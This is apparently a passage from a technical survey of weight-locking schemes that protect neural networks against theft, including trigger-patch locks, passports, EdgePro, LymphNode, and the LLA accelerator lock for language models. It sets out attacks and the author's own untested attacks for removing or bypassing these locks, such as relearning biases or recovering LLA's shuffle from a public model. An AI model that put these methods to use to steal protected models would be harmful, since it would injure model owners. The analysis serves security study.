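Accuracy without the patch depends mostly on how large the owner makes the random biases. If one bias is far larger than any normal difference between scores, the network gives the same answer for every picture. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, that answer is right about one time in 1,000.

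### Pruning, fine-tuning and one missing number

Pruning means deleting the weights or neurons that seem to matter least, usually the smallest ones. Owners prune a network to shrink it, and a thief might do so to try to remove the lock. Sutton and colleagues pruned their networks with standard methods and report that the detector's response to the trigger changed relatively little. This suggests that a customer could shrink the network and keep using the patch. But the detector's response doesn't measure how accurate the pruned network is without the patch, which is what a thief needs to know.

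Their argument about fine-tuning has the same gap. They prove that if fine-tuning changes the detector's response by at most $\delta$, the false-alarm bound still holds with $\Delta$ reduced by $\delta$. They expect $\delta$ to be small and present experiments to support this. But a thief who fine-tunes the network doesn't need to change the detector, because training could correct the output biases instead.

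They also argue that finding the lock wouldn't help a thief. Deleting the detector removes the only signal that can switch off the disruptor. If the thief deletes the disruptor instead, the network stays impaired because its original biases are still missing, and recovering them requires knowing $g$.

But $g$ is a single number, and the file contains both $r$ and $q$. The original biases are $r + gq$, so a thief could try a few hundred values of $g$ on a handful of labelled pictures and keep the best. The thief may not need labels, because the output biases of a trained classifier are usually small. In the three-class example, $r + gq$ is smallest when $g = 4.06$, which gives biases of −0.02, −0.03 and −0.01. These are close enough to the originals to change very few answers. Setting all the biases to zero would probably work nearly as well.

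A thief who hasn't noticed the formula could relearn the biases from labelled pictures and leave every other weight alone. ImageNet would need only 1,000 biases, a tiny share of the network, and training them alone can't get stuck in a false optimum. Sutton and colleagues tested none of these attacks, which are inferences from their algorithm. The extra block in a locked transformer looks even easier to remove. The standard ViT-B-16 has 12 blocks, so a copy with 13 would stand out, and skipping the added one should restore most of the accuracy.

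All of this assumes that the thief can find the lock. In the basic version, the reserved channel is easy to spot because nearly all its weights are zero. Sutton and colleagues suggest hiding it by adding small random values, and using several detectors and disruptors together. They say in their experience even mild hiding makes a lock hard to find, but they report no test in which anyone tried to find one.

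The owner can give each customer a copy of the same network with a different patch. This is one of the lock's selling points, but it could also help a thief, because two customers who compare their files would see which weights differ. If both copies have the basic lock, $r + gq$ must give the same biases in each. This gives the customers 1,000 equations for two unknown signals, which they could solve without any pictures.

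### Rebuilding the patch

A thief could also leave the lock in place and try to make a new key. Sutton and colleagues argue that a locked network doesn't reveal what the patch looks like. Without the patch, the ReLU blocks the detector's output, so changing a pixel slightly doesn't affect the answer through the detector. Their saliency maps, which measure how much each pixel affects the answer, don't show where the patch should go.

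This works against someone who studies only the network's answers. But a thief with the file can look at the detector's value before the ReLU, where small changes to the pixels do show up, and increase it step by step as the owner did. A thief who doesn't know which filter is the detector can make a patch for each filter in turn, which takes at most 256 searches in a layer with 256 filters, and test each patch on a few labelled pictures. The new patch can differ from the owner's, but the thief would need to adjust the strength of its signal to be close to $g$. This attack is also untested.

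### Passports

Overwritten biases are close to what an earlier lock hides, and that lock has a published attack. Image networks usually have a normalization layer after each convolution, which multiplies each channel by a scale factor and adds a bias. Fan, Ng and Chan (2019), in *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, leave these numbers out of the file. The network calculates them from a secret passport $P$:

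$$\gamma = \text{Avg}(W * P_\gamma), \qquad \beta = \text{Avg}(W * P_\beta)$$

Here $W$ is the layer's filters, $*$ means sliding them across the passport, and Avg is the average for each channel. The owner trains the network with the passport in place. With a forged passport, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 10%, which is no better than guessing.

The main purpose of passports was to settle ownership disputes. A thief can often forge a second watermark and claim to be the owner, but a forged passport would ruin the network's accuracy. Only one of the three versions works as a lock, because in the other two the customer's copy runs without a passport. The locking version takes about 10% more computation.

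*Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker who has all the filters and up to 10% of the training data. The attacker learns the scale factors and biases directly instead of guessing the passport. In the plain version, every scale factor starts at 1 and every bias at 0, and training adjusts only these numbers. ResNet-18 has fewer than 10,000 of them, compared with about 11 million weights in total.

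Fan and colleagues had relied on scale factors rarely changing sign during training. To make sign changes easier, Chen, Tian and colleagues pass all of a layer's scale factors through a small two-layer network and train the network as well. Its output doesn't depend on the picture, so after training the attacker can keep the final scale factors and throw the small network away.

| Network and data | Labelled pictures | With the passport | Plain attack | With the small networks |
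|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 90.20% | 83.62% | 88.16% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 90.20% | 64.82% | 84.22% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 75.05% | 70.73% | 73.26% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 75.05% | 53.91% | 70.12% |

In the last row, the 1,000 CIFAR-100 pictures amount to only ten for each of the 100 classes. Chen, Tian and colleagues give no from-scratch baseline, but a new network trained on so few pictures would score far below 70%, so nearly all of that accuracy must come from the stolen filters.

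More passport layers didn't help much. A ResNet-18 with 18 of them had an accuracy of 94.81% with its passport and 92.11% after the attack. The attack also worked with 10,000 pictures that the owner had never used for training, restoring accuracy to 92.17%, compared with 93.12% originally. It did worse on Caltech-256, a harder set of photographs, where it restored a network with ten passport layers to 47.85%, compared with 55.43% originally.

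The attacker's values differ from the owner's. In the ResNet-18 with 18 passport layers, about 47% of the scale factors had the wrong sign, which is little better than guessing. The attack failed on fidelity, but the network was nearly as accurate as before.

This makes the relearning attack on the trigger-patch lock more plausible, because the attacker would have to learn only the output biases, with no missing scale factors in earlier layers. It also suggests a possible attack on HPNN that nobody tried in these experiments. A fine-tuning attacker could give each protected neuron its own scale factor and train those factors, so that correcting a wrong key bit takes one sign change instead of a whole row of them.

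### EdgePro's authorised neurons

*Edge Deep Learning Model Protection via Neuron Authorization* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) presents EdgePro, a lock that fixes the outputs of a few secret neurons. The owner randomly picks 5% of the neurons in each layer and gives each one a locking value between 0 and 1. Each layer also gets a secret scale factor between 0.2 and 1. To unlock the network, the device replaces the chosen neurons' outputs with their locking values and applies the scale factors.

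The owner splits the training data in half and alternates between training on one half with the secret settings on and correct labels, and on the other with the settings off and random wrong labels. The network therefore learns to give bad answers without the key. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 scored 87.10% with the key and 11.71% without it, compared with 87.28% for a normally trained network. A VGG-19 on CIFAR-100 lost more, scoring 70.52% with the key against 73.77% normally.

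Chen, Zheng and colleagues tested pruning by deleting the neurons that seemed least important, according to three measures. The table shows the attacker's best result across the three.

| Network | No key, before pruning | Best after pruning | With the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 11.10% | 62.33% | 97.90% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 9.50% | 22.53% | 87.61% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-100 | 1.00% | 6.73% | 73.77% |
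| DenseNet-121, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.35% | 8.00% | 55.10% |

They conclude that pruning can't break the lock. That seems fair for the three larger networks, but LeNet-5 recovered more than half of its lost accuracy without further training. An attacker would normally fine-tune a network after pruning it, so these figures are a minimum for the accuracy an attacker could recover.

They also searched for the key directly, on LeNet-5 networks with only one or two secret neurons. The attacker knew the scale factors and which layers held the neurons. In one test, the secret was neuron 29 of the fourth layer, with a value of 0.7. After 16 seconds, the search found a wrong key that still restored accuracy to 97.90%, as had happened with passports; it set neuron 1 to 0.5. With two secret neurons, the search took 48,066 seconds (about 13 hours), and when the attacker didn't know the layers, the search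 ran out of time.

An attacker may be able to avoid that increase, which comes from trying combinations of neurons and values. A neuron with a fixed output adds a fixed amount to each neuron it feeds, so the unlocked network is the same as an ordinary one with 5% of its neurons deleted, some biases changed, and a scale factor on each layer. The attacker could give every neuron a trainable scale factor, where zero means deletion, and learn these factors together with the biases, as in the attack on passports.

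Chen, Zheng and colleagues tested ordinary fine-tuning, using 10% of the test data. EdgePro resisted this attack better than three other locks, and on the two harder datasets its accuracy afterwards was about a quarter of theirs. But they give no baseline trained from scratch, and they did not restrict training to scale factors and biases.

### LymphNode

*LymphNode* (May 2026) also adds a lock to a finished network. By default, the lock adds a fixed pattern of noise to some of the network's channels. The owner designs the noise to cause as many errors as possible, which takes only 50 to 100 sample pictures. An authorised picture carries a hidden 32-bit credential, and the network cancels the noise when it detects the credential.

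The network checks for the credential in 32 chosen outputs of its first layer, reading the sixth binary digit after the point in each. An output of 0.70 gives 0.70 × 64 = 44.8, which rounds down to an even number, so the bit is 0. An output of 0.71 gives 45.44, which rounds down to an odd number, so the bit is 1. An authorised user changes the picture very slightly until all 32 bits match the required values. About one ordinary picture in 4.3 billion matches by chance.

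On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 had 94.5% accuracy on authorised pictures. On unauthorised pictures, its accuracy was 88.6% with noise in 20% of the channels, 36.4% with noise in 40%, and 13.6% with noise in 60%. The lock therefore has to add noise to a sizeable share of the channels before accuracy drops much.

The defence assumes that the attacker can only send queries and that the machine running the network is secure. Under those conditions, a substitute network trained on 50,000 answers from the locked network reached only 15.28% accuracy, against 85.24% for one trained on an unprotected network's answers. A customer with valid credentials would still get correct answers and could train a substitute on them.

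In a further experiment, the attacker has the network's parameters and 10% of the CIFAR-10 training data but does not know how the lock works. After 50 epochs (passes through the data) of fine-tuning, accuracy recovered to 52.46%, compared with about 95% originally. *LymphNode* presents this as effective resistance, similar to that of a passport-protected network, which recovered to 54.89% in the same test.

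There is no from-scratch baseline, but 52% is low for 5,000 labelled CIFAR-10 photographs, and a new network trained carefully on that many should do clearly better. If so, this attacker gained nothing from the stolen weights, but the training recipe may be the reason. Two other locks in the comparison, which work quite differently, also ended up at about 53%, which suggests that the recipe set the limit. Chen, Tian and colleagues' attack on passports also suggests this, since it reached 92.11% with the same share of CIFAR-10.

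An attacker who knows how the lock works has no reason to fine-tune, because the original weights are still in the file and deleting the step that adds the noise would restore the network completely. *LymphNode* acknowledges that someone who can change the parameters could in theory find and bypass the lock, and suggests hiding the code or having hardware check that it is intact.

It also claims that pruning can't remove the lock, because the noise is in the most important channels and deleting those would ruin the network. It reports no pruning experiment. The argument holds if an attacker deletes whole channels, but an attacker can instead remove the noise and keep the channels.

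To test whether the credential could be forged, *LymphNode* gave an attacker 500 pairs of authorised and unauthorised pictures and trained a network to turn the unauthorised kind into the authorised kind. None of the forgeries passed. The paper doesn't test a simpler attack by someone who also has the first layer's weights. They could compute that layer's outputs for the authorised pictures and look for positions where the sixth binary digit never changes. Those positions would reveal the location and value of the credential's bits.

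### Separable and entangled locks

A lock made of a few separate parts is easy to remove because the rest of the network still works. The owner can add the lock to a finished network in minutes, without training data. But the file then still contains almost everything that training produced, in its original form, so the attacker has very little to repair.

The trigger-patch lock overwrites something useful, the output biases, much as a circuit can be changed so that it fails when someone cuts out its lock. This protects the network only if the overwritten part is hard to replace. Output biases are a poor choice because they contain little of what the network has learned. Spreading the lock over ten disruptors would give the attacker more parts to find and ten unknown signals instead of one, but ten numbers are still very few to learn from labelled pictures.

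Passports and EdgePro train the lock and the weights together, so there is no original unlocked network for the attacker to restore. The attacker must instead find lock settings that suit the existing weights. Many different settings work, and each partial improvement raises accuracy, as with the column swaps, so the attacker can find working settings gradually by training.

Chen, Tian and colleagues suggest two ways to strengthen passports but test neither. They propose using a secret key to choose where the passport layers go, or tying the passport to the network's activations instead of its weights. Hiding the locations would help only if the attacker could neither tell which layers lack their scale factors nor relearn the scale factors in every layer.

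*DNNShield* (Stang, Krauß and Dmitrienko, 2024) responds to the attack by replacing passports with layers that never change during training. One type multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, and the other rearranges them in a fixed order. The surrounding weights adapt to these layers, so removing the layers should damage the network. The multiplying layers add less than 5% to the running time. However, the layers are meant to prove ownership, so the numbers are public and anyone can run the network.

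An owner could turn either type into a lock by keeping its settings secret. Secret multipliers would have the same weakness as passports, since an attacker could relearn them as scale factors. A secret order should be harder to relearn, because no small training step leads from one order to another.

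## LLA: locking language models in the accelerator

The owner of a finished language model can lock it with LLA, without retraining, by shuffling some of the values inside one of its blocks into a secret order before publishing it. A small circuit in the customer's AI accelerator holds the key and undoes the shuffle whenever the model runs. Li and colleagues designed LLA after their attack on HPNN, posted it in December 2025 and published it in the proceedings of the AAAI conference the following March.

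### Why language models are hard to lock

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers. These lists pass through a stack of blocks. Every block has an attention module, which lets tokens exchange information, and a feed-forward network (FFN), which works on each token separately. A standard FFN computes

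$$Y = \sigma(XW^{up})\,W^{down}$$

where each row of $X$ is one token's list, $W^{up}$ and $W^{down}$ are weights, and $\sigma$ is the activation function. In the smallest models that Li and colleagues tested, $W^{up}$ expands the list from 3,072 numbers to 9,216, and $W^{down}$ shrinks it back. Each of the 9,216 numbers is the output of one neuron.

A lock that disturbs a few hundred randomly chosen neurons has very little effect. Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that removing a quarter of the layers from Llama2-13B lowers its performance only slightly, and that over 95% of the FFN neurons in OPT-175B are inactive during inference. Shuffling the outputs of inactive ReLU neurons changes nothing, because those outputs are all zero.

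But language models also contain outliers, a few values far larger than the rest. According to one study that Li and colleagues cite, suppressing the top six outliers in Llama-7B did more harm than deleting hundreds of thousands of normal weights. Outliers usually appear around the second block, stay at the same positions in the list from block to block, and fade near the end.

### Choosing the neurons

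LLA locks the neurons that produce these outliers. The owner feeds the model random inputs and finds the first block whose FFN output has outliers. A position counts as an outlier if its average size is more than five times the mean over all positions. The owner then scores every neuron $j$ in that FFN:

$$s_j = \bar{u}_j \sum_{i \in O} \left|W^{down}_{j,i}\right|$$

Here $O$ is the set of outlier positions and $\bar{u}_j$ is the average size of the neuron's output. A neuron with an average output size of 10 and weights of 0.5 and −0.3 to the two outlier positions scores 8. LLA protects the neurons with the highest scores.

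Li and colleagues use the first block with outliers. The outliers keep the same positions across blocks, so if they used a later block, an earlier one could reveal information. The block they used was the first in one of their four models and the second in the other three.

### Rotating and shuffling

Shuffling the protected neurons directly would leave a weakness. An attacker could mute them one at a time, find the few that matter most, and try every order for those few. LLA therefore mixes the values before it shuffles them. It multiplies them by a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all 1 or −1 (before scaling) and whose rows are perpendicular to each other. For four values, the scaled matrix is

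$$H = \frac{1}{2}\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 & 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 & -1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 & -1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

Suppose four neurons output 0, 8, 2 and 0. Multiplying this list by $H$ gives 5, −3, 3 and −5, so the 8 is now spread over all four places. If a wrong key swaps the first two numbers, the list becomes −3, 5, 3, −5, and rotating it back gives 0, 0, 2 and −8. One wrong swap has moved the largest value to a different neuron and reversed its sign. (LLA also applies random sign changes, which this example leaves out.)

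The full lock uses three matrices. $P$ moves the protected neurons to the front of the list, $R$ applies the rotation to them, and $K$ shuffles the results within groups of 16. All three are orthogonal, so multiplying one by its transpose (the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged) gives the identity matrix $I$, which changes nothing. The owner inserts each matrix together with its transpose:

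$$Y = \sigma(XW^{up}P)\,R\,K\,\left(K^{T}R^{T}P^{T}W^{down}\right)$$

The shuffle cancels first because $KK^T = I$, and then the rotation cancels because $RR^T = I$. This leaves $\sigma(XW^{up}P)P^TW^{down}$. The activation function acts on each number separately, so $P$ can reorder the neurons before or after it with the same result. $P$ and $P^T$ therefore cancel too, leaving the original FFN.

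The owner computes $W^{up}P$ and $K^TR^TP^TW^{down}$ and publishes the two products as ordinary weight matrices. $R$ has to remain a separate step because it sits between the activation function and $K$. The published file omits only $K$, which the chip supplies.

### Switches and key bits

Many accelerators do their matrix arithmetic in a systolic array, a grid of small units that each multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total. LLA attaches switching networks to the array's outputs. One key bit determines whether each switch swaps its two input values or passes them through unchanged. When the array is working on other parts of the model, these networks leave the order of the outputs unchanged.

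Li and colleagues use a Beneš network, an arrangement of switches that can put its inputs in any order. For 16 values it has seven stages of eight switches, so it needs 56 key bits, or 3.5 per neuron. Protecting 2,048 neurons takes 128 groups of 16, or 128 × 56 = 7,168 key bits.

The key's length slightly overstates the lock's strength, because the key is longer than the secret it encodes. Sixteen values have 16!, or about 21 trillion, possible orders, which take only about 44 bits to specify. A 56-bit key has $2^{56}$ possible values, so on average about 3,400 keys produce the same order, and any of them unlocks the group. The full 7,168-bit key therefore encodes about 5,660 bits of information, which is still far too much for brute force.

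Most of the extra computation comes from the rotation, which takes $2{,}048^2$, or about 4.2 million, multiplications per token when 2,048 neurons are protected. A model with 4 to 8 billion parameters does roughly one multiplication per parameter, so the rotation adds about 0.05 to 0.1%, which fits the reported overhead of less than 0.1%. But the extra computation grows with the square of the number of protected neurons. By the same estimate, protecting 8,192 of them would add between 0.8 and 1.7%, and the key would have 28,672 bits. Li and colleagues' best results against attacks come from this larger version, not the one with the low overhead.

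### Results on four models

Li and colleagues tested LLA on four public language models from the Minitron family, each with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They measured performance with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The original models scored between 0.546 and 0.652 on MMLU.

They tried ten random keys in each setting. LLA made the models unusable in every setting, while HPNN degraded them only slightly in most. This agrees with their earlier tests, in which a wrong HPNN key barely affected ResNet and the vision transformer.

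The improvement over HPNN comes mainly from choosing the right neurons and mixing them with a rotation. When Li and colleagues picked the block or the neurons without regard to outliers, wrong keys did minimal damage. When they left out the rotation, some random keys still gave fairly good performance because they left most of the critical neurons in place. If a single neuron accounted for most of the performance, about one random key in 16 would leave it in place. When they kept both the selection and the rotation but flipped signs instead of shuffling, every key they tried still ruined performance.

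They then attacked their own lock in two ways. The first used a genetic algorithm that swapped pairs of neurons within a group. The second, which worked better, replaced each group's shuffle with a 16 × 16 table of adjustable numbers and trained the tables until the model's answers resembled the oracle's. After training, it set the largest entry in each column to 1 and the rest to 0.

The attacks put at most 86% of the protected neurons back in place when there were 256 of them, and at most 38% when there were 8,192. Random guessing would get about 6%. Larger groups also made the lock harder to attack but required a longer key. Attackers who could query an oracle did better than those who had only text to train on.

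### What a partly correct order is worth

Li and colleagues take these fidelities as a sign that an attacker can't recover the original model. The algebra of the rotation gives them a more exact meaning. Suppose the attacker uses a guess $K'$ in place of $K$. The protected values then pass through

$$R\,K'K^{T}R^{T}$$

instead of the identity. Within the protected part, $K'K^T$ has a 1 on its diagonal for every neuron that the guess puts back in place. A rotation doesn't change the sum of a matrix's diagonal, so the average entry on the diagonal of the whole product equals the fidelity. At 38% fidelity, a protected neuron therefore keeps on average 38% of its own value, and the rest of what it passes on is a mixture of other neurons' values. With a random key it keeps about 6%, which explains why wrong keys do so much damage.

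This also means that a partly correct order gives a partly correct FFN. Each correction brings the output a little closer to the true one, so the attacker still gets the kind of gradual signal that Basak and colleagues used against column swaps. The rotation spreads this signal evenly over all the neurons, so an attacker can't concentrate on a few important ones.

### Why sign flips were easier to recover

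Li and colleagues also attacked the version with sign flips, using the learning step from their 2024 attack on HPNN. On Llama-3.1 Minitron 4B W, this recovered 100% of the key bits under several settings.

An unknown sign needs one adjustable number per neuron, while the tables for a shuffle need 16. For 2,048 neurons, that makes 2,048 numbers for the signs and 32,768 for the shuffles. Training can also move a sign smoothly from one value to the other through zero, where the neuron is silent. A half-learned shuffle blends the values of up to 16 neurons, and training has to settle on one of many competing arrangements.

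This explains why sign flips are the weaker lock in general, but not why the attack recovered the whole key from only one of the four models. Li and colleagues don't explain that result. That model has a gated FFN, in which a second set of weights rescales the neurons' outputs, but so does Mistral NeMo Minitron 8B, so the gate alone can't explain the difference.

### Two hours on one graphics card

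The designers carried out all these attacks themselves. They used a workstation with one NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics card, stopped each run after 7,200 seconds, and reported the best of three attempts. A thief who wants a commercial model has more time. Renting 100 such cards for a week would give 8,400 times as much computing per attempt, but that helps only if the search hasn't already got stuck.

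The attack could also be better. Choosing the largest entry in each column separately can send two neurons to the same place, which no real key does. A standard assignment algorithm would find the best valid order. The attacker could then try swapping pairs within each group and keep the swaps that brought the output closer to the oracle's. A group of 16 has 120 pairs, so one pass over 256 neurons would take 1,920 trials. An attacker who starts with 86% of the neurons in place may not need much more correction than this. Li and colleagues' 2024 attack on HPNN included a correction step after training, but they describe none here.

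Other claims have no experiments behind them. Li and colleagues argue that their own geometric attack would fail because all the key bits sit in one layer that is wider than its input, and because the rotation ties them together. They also say that fine-tuning under a fixed wrong key can take more resources than training from scratch. The fine-tuning claim is harder to believe for a language model than for a small image classifier, because the lock damages only one block and the others keep their original weights, which took a great deal of text and computing to train.

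The LLA paper predicts that the lock will protect larger models better, since they usually have more outliers. This is plausible but untested. The paper acknowledges that the lock works less well on very small models, which lack prominent outliers.

### Running another model on the chip

LLA assumes that users can't run unauthorised models on the locked accelerator. Otherwise, a customer could quickly break the lock with a tiny model that sends the numbers 1 to 16 into each switching network and prints the output. The order of the output would reveal the shuffle in every group without a search.

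The chip therefore has to check that a model is genuine before it enables the key. The check has to cover every weight, because a customer could get the same information by altering a few matrices in an authorised file. The chip could still run other people's models with the locking circuit switched off. The lock's security depends on this check as much as on the shuffle. Li and colleagues mention tamper-proof memory and other places to keep the key, but they don't describe how the accelerator would distinguish an authorised model from an altered one.

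### Replacing the locked part

Li and colleagues concede that an attacker with enough computing power might also use distillation to train a substitute for the whole protected block, without needing the key. They leave this problem for future work and don't estimate how much computing power the attack would need.

The attacker would start with a large advantage over someone copying a whole model. The blocks before the locked one are public, so the attacker can calculate its exact input. The blocks after it are also public, so the attacker can work backwards from an error in the final answer to find how to adjust a substitute for the locked block.

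The substitute can also be much smaller than a block. The attention module, $W^{up}$ and the rotation still work, so the attacker lacks only the product of $K$ and the rows of the published down matrix that $K$ reorders. With 2,048 protected neurons and hidden vectors of 3,072 numbers, this product has about 6.3 million weights, or roughly one in 600 of the weights in a 4-billion-parameter model. If the attacker could see the FFN's output directly, 2,048 suitably varied tokens would give enough linear equations to solve for all the missing weights. In practice the attacker sees only the model's final answers, so they would have to learn the weights by training, which would take more text.

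Sakamoto and colleagues give some evidence that replacing parts of a language model this way is practical. Their method of locking a model against fine-tuning distils its pretrained weights into a different architecture, and they report that locked versions of Qwen3 kept the original capabilities. However, they had the true weights to copy, whereas an LLA attacker has only the oracle's outputs.

An attacker without an oracle can train on ordinary text, because the next word in a document serves as the correct label. The shortage of labelled data that limits many attacks on image classifiers is therefore hardly a problem. The from-scratch baseline is also very low for anyone who can't afford to pretrain a language model, so even an imperfect repair could make the stolen weights valuable.

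The attacker could also simply delete the protected neurons or skip the locked FFN, then fine-tune the remaining model. Deleting the neurons would probably damage the model badly at first, because they produce the outliers, but Li and colleagues report no test of how much training would be needed to repair the damage.

### Reading the shuffle from a public model

As of October 2026, nobody outside the group seems to have published an attack on LLA, but researchers have broken related ways of disguising language-model weights. These protect models that run partly in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a processor that the device's owner can't inspect. Most TEEs are too small and slow to run a whole language model, so the TEE disguises the large weight matrices, lets an ordinary graphics processor (GPU) do the multiplications, and corrects the results. *Vulnerabilities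 in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) notes that newer confidential-computing hardware is beginning to remove this limit but isn't yet widely available.

*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) attacks disguises that reorder or rescale the columns of a weight matrix. Neither operation changes a column's direction. If the owner fine-tuned a public model, most columns still point almost the same way as the public ones, so the attacker can match each disguised column to the public column at the smallest angle. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to a wider family of disguises.

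The wider family also adds noise to the weights, in a few entries or a few directions. Zhou and colleagues remove most of this noise by comparing several disguised copies of the same matrix, then fine-tune the result on no more than 1% of the original amount of training data. They report extracting accurate copies of protected models in tests on BERT, a vision transformer and two Qwen2.5 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Their proposed defence, which includes mixing columns together, reduced the attack's accuracy on average to that of an attacker who sees only the model's answers. They tested it only against their existing attack and do not claim it stops every attack.

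LLA's rotation already mixes the rows of $W^{down}$, so matching them directly to a public model wouldn't work. But the rotation matrix is in the published file, and an attacker could apply it to the public model too:

1. Compare the columns of the locked up matrix with those of the public one. Their order reveals $P$.
2. Calculate $R^TP^TW$, where $W$ is the public model's down matrix.
3. Within each group of 16, match the rows of this result to the most similar rows of the locked down matrix. Their order reveals $K$.

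This attack is an inference from the matrix identity, and nobody has tested it on LLA. It would need no oracle or text, and it would recover the owner's exact weights, including any changes from fine-tuning. An attacker who can read $R$ can account for its random signs, which Li and colleagues say help to hide what $K$ leaks. The attack should work unless fine-tuning changed the locked layer greatly. It would not work against an owner who trained the model from scratch and never published an earlier version.

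### Slowing a model down on the wrong hardware

LLA needs a new kind of accelerator and a secure place to keep the key. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* instead tries to use differences between existing chips, often without a stored key. Its soft locks rely on differences in which chips support pruning and quantization (storing weights with fewer bits), two techniques that reduce the computation or memory a model needs.

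To make a model fail when pruned, the owner fine-tunes it with the loss

$$L(f_{p_1}) + \lambda\left(\varepsilon - L(f_{p_2})\right)^2$$

where $L(f_p)$ is the model's error after pruning a share $p$ of its weights. Training lowers the error at the authorised level $p_1$ and pushes the error at the forbidden level $p_2$ towards a target $\varepsilon$. The experiments used a target of 5. On a ten-class task, giving every class equal odds produces an error of only 2.3, so the target asks for confidently wrong answers.

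The table gives results for a forbidden pruning level of 25%. The last column shows that ordinary models tolerate this much pruning well, so the damage comes from the lock.

| Network and task | Locked, not pruned | Locked, 25% pruned | Ordinary, 25% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 93% | 10% | 93% |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-100 | 78% | 1% | 77% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 93% | 1% | 90% |
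| BERT, SST-2 film reviews | 93% | 50% | 92% |

Quantization locks worked when the forbidden format was less precise than the authorised one. A ResNet18 scored 90% with 16-bit numbers and lost 62 points when converted to 8-bit integers. But the method couldn't separate two 8-bit formats. In that test, the authorised version fell to 47%, and the unauthorised one was only six points worse.

The unpruned models in the table run normally on any machine with enough memory and speed, so the lock stops only thieves who need the pruned version. An owner could instead authorise only the pruned version, or only a particular number format. A thief without the right chip would then have to imitate that chip in software. With the language model OPT-2.7B, imitation increased the time for one batch from 436 to 830 milliseconds for pruning and from 584 to 1,098 milliseconds for quantization. Roughly doubling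 the running cost might deter a business with thin margins, but the increase is small compared with the cost of training a model.

Retraining can also remove a soft lock. When the forbidden level was 50% pruning, the two ResNets recovered most of their accuracy on CIFAR-100 after about five passes through the data. At 5% and 25%, retraining didn't restore them to the accuracy of an ordinary pruned model. Adding random noise to the weights requires no data and hardly any computing. It restored much of the accuracy in some cases but almost none in others, so the owner has to choose the lock's settings carefully.

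### Fingerprints as keys

The hard locks measure a fingerprint from the authorised hardware and use it to scramble the weights. A ResNet18 kept its original accuracy of 95.4% with the right fingerprint and scored 10% with any other. The paper proposes three sources for the fingerprint: the number of clock cycles that a GPU takes to do some additions, the rounding errors it makes in a series of layers, and a PUF in its memory.

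The clock fingerprint has at most 20 bits, or about a million possible values. If the owner scrambled the weights with AES, trying one value takes 0.3 seconds of processor time, so trying them all would take about 3.6 days on one core, or under an hour on 100. Wrong AES keys are easy to recognise because they turn the weights into evenly spread random numbers, while real weights cluster around zero.

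LLA slows down guessing by making the weights look normal even when the key is wrong. The owner converts the weights into evenly spread numbers before encrypting them, and the computer reverses the conversion after decryption. The thief then has to run the network on test data to check each guess. Shuffling all the weights has a similar effect. On the small test network, these methods raised the time per guess to 1.3 and 2.7 seconds, and the increase should be larger for bigger models. But a million guesses at 2.7 seconds each would still take only about eight hours on 100 cores.

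A thief may not need to guess the key. The RTX 3090, a consumer card, has the same clock fingerprint as the professional RTX A6000, and the paper includes the program that measures it. Anyone who can borrow or rent the right model of GPU can run the program and get the key. A hash function turns the rounding-error fingerprint into 256 bits, but these bits are only as hard to guess as the combination of GPU and software that produced the fingerprint. The paper lists 27 fingerprints from its own tests, and a thief could build a similar list.

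Fingerprints that depend on software can also lock out paying customers. The clock fingerprint of the RTX A6000 changed between versions of the software used to run neural networks, so a routine update could make a customer's model useless. The memory PUF has more than 256 bits, too many to guess, and the owner can use it to tie a model to a single device. But its estimated error rate is about 5%, so it needs error correction.

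All these hard locks restore the weights when the model loads and leave them in memory, where a customer with the authorised GPU could copy them. The paper's threat model excludes attackers with physical access to the authorised hardware, and the paper states that none of its mechanisms provides security on its own.
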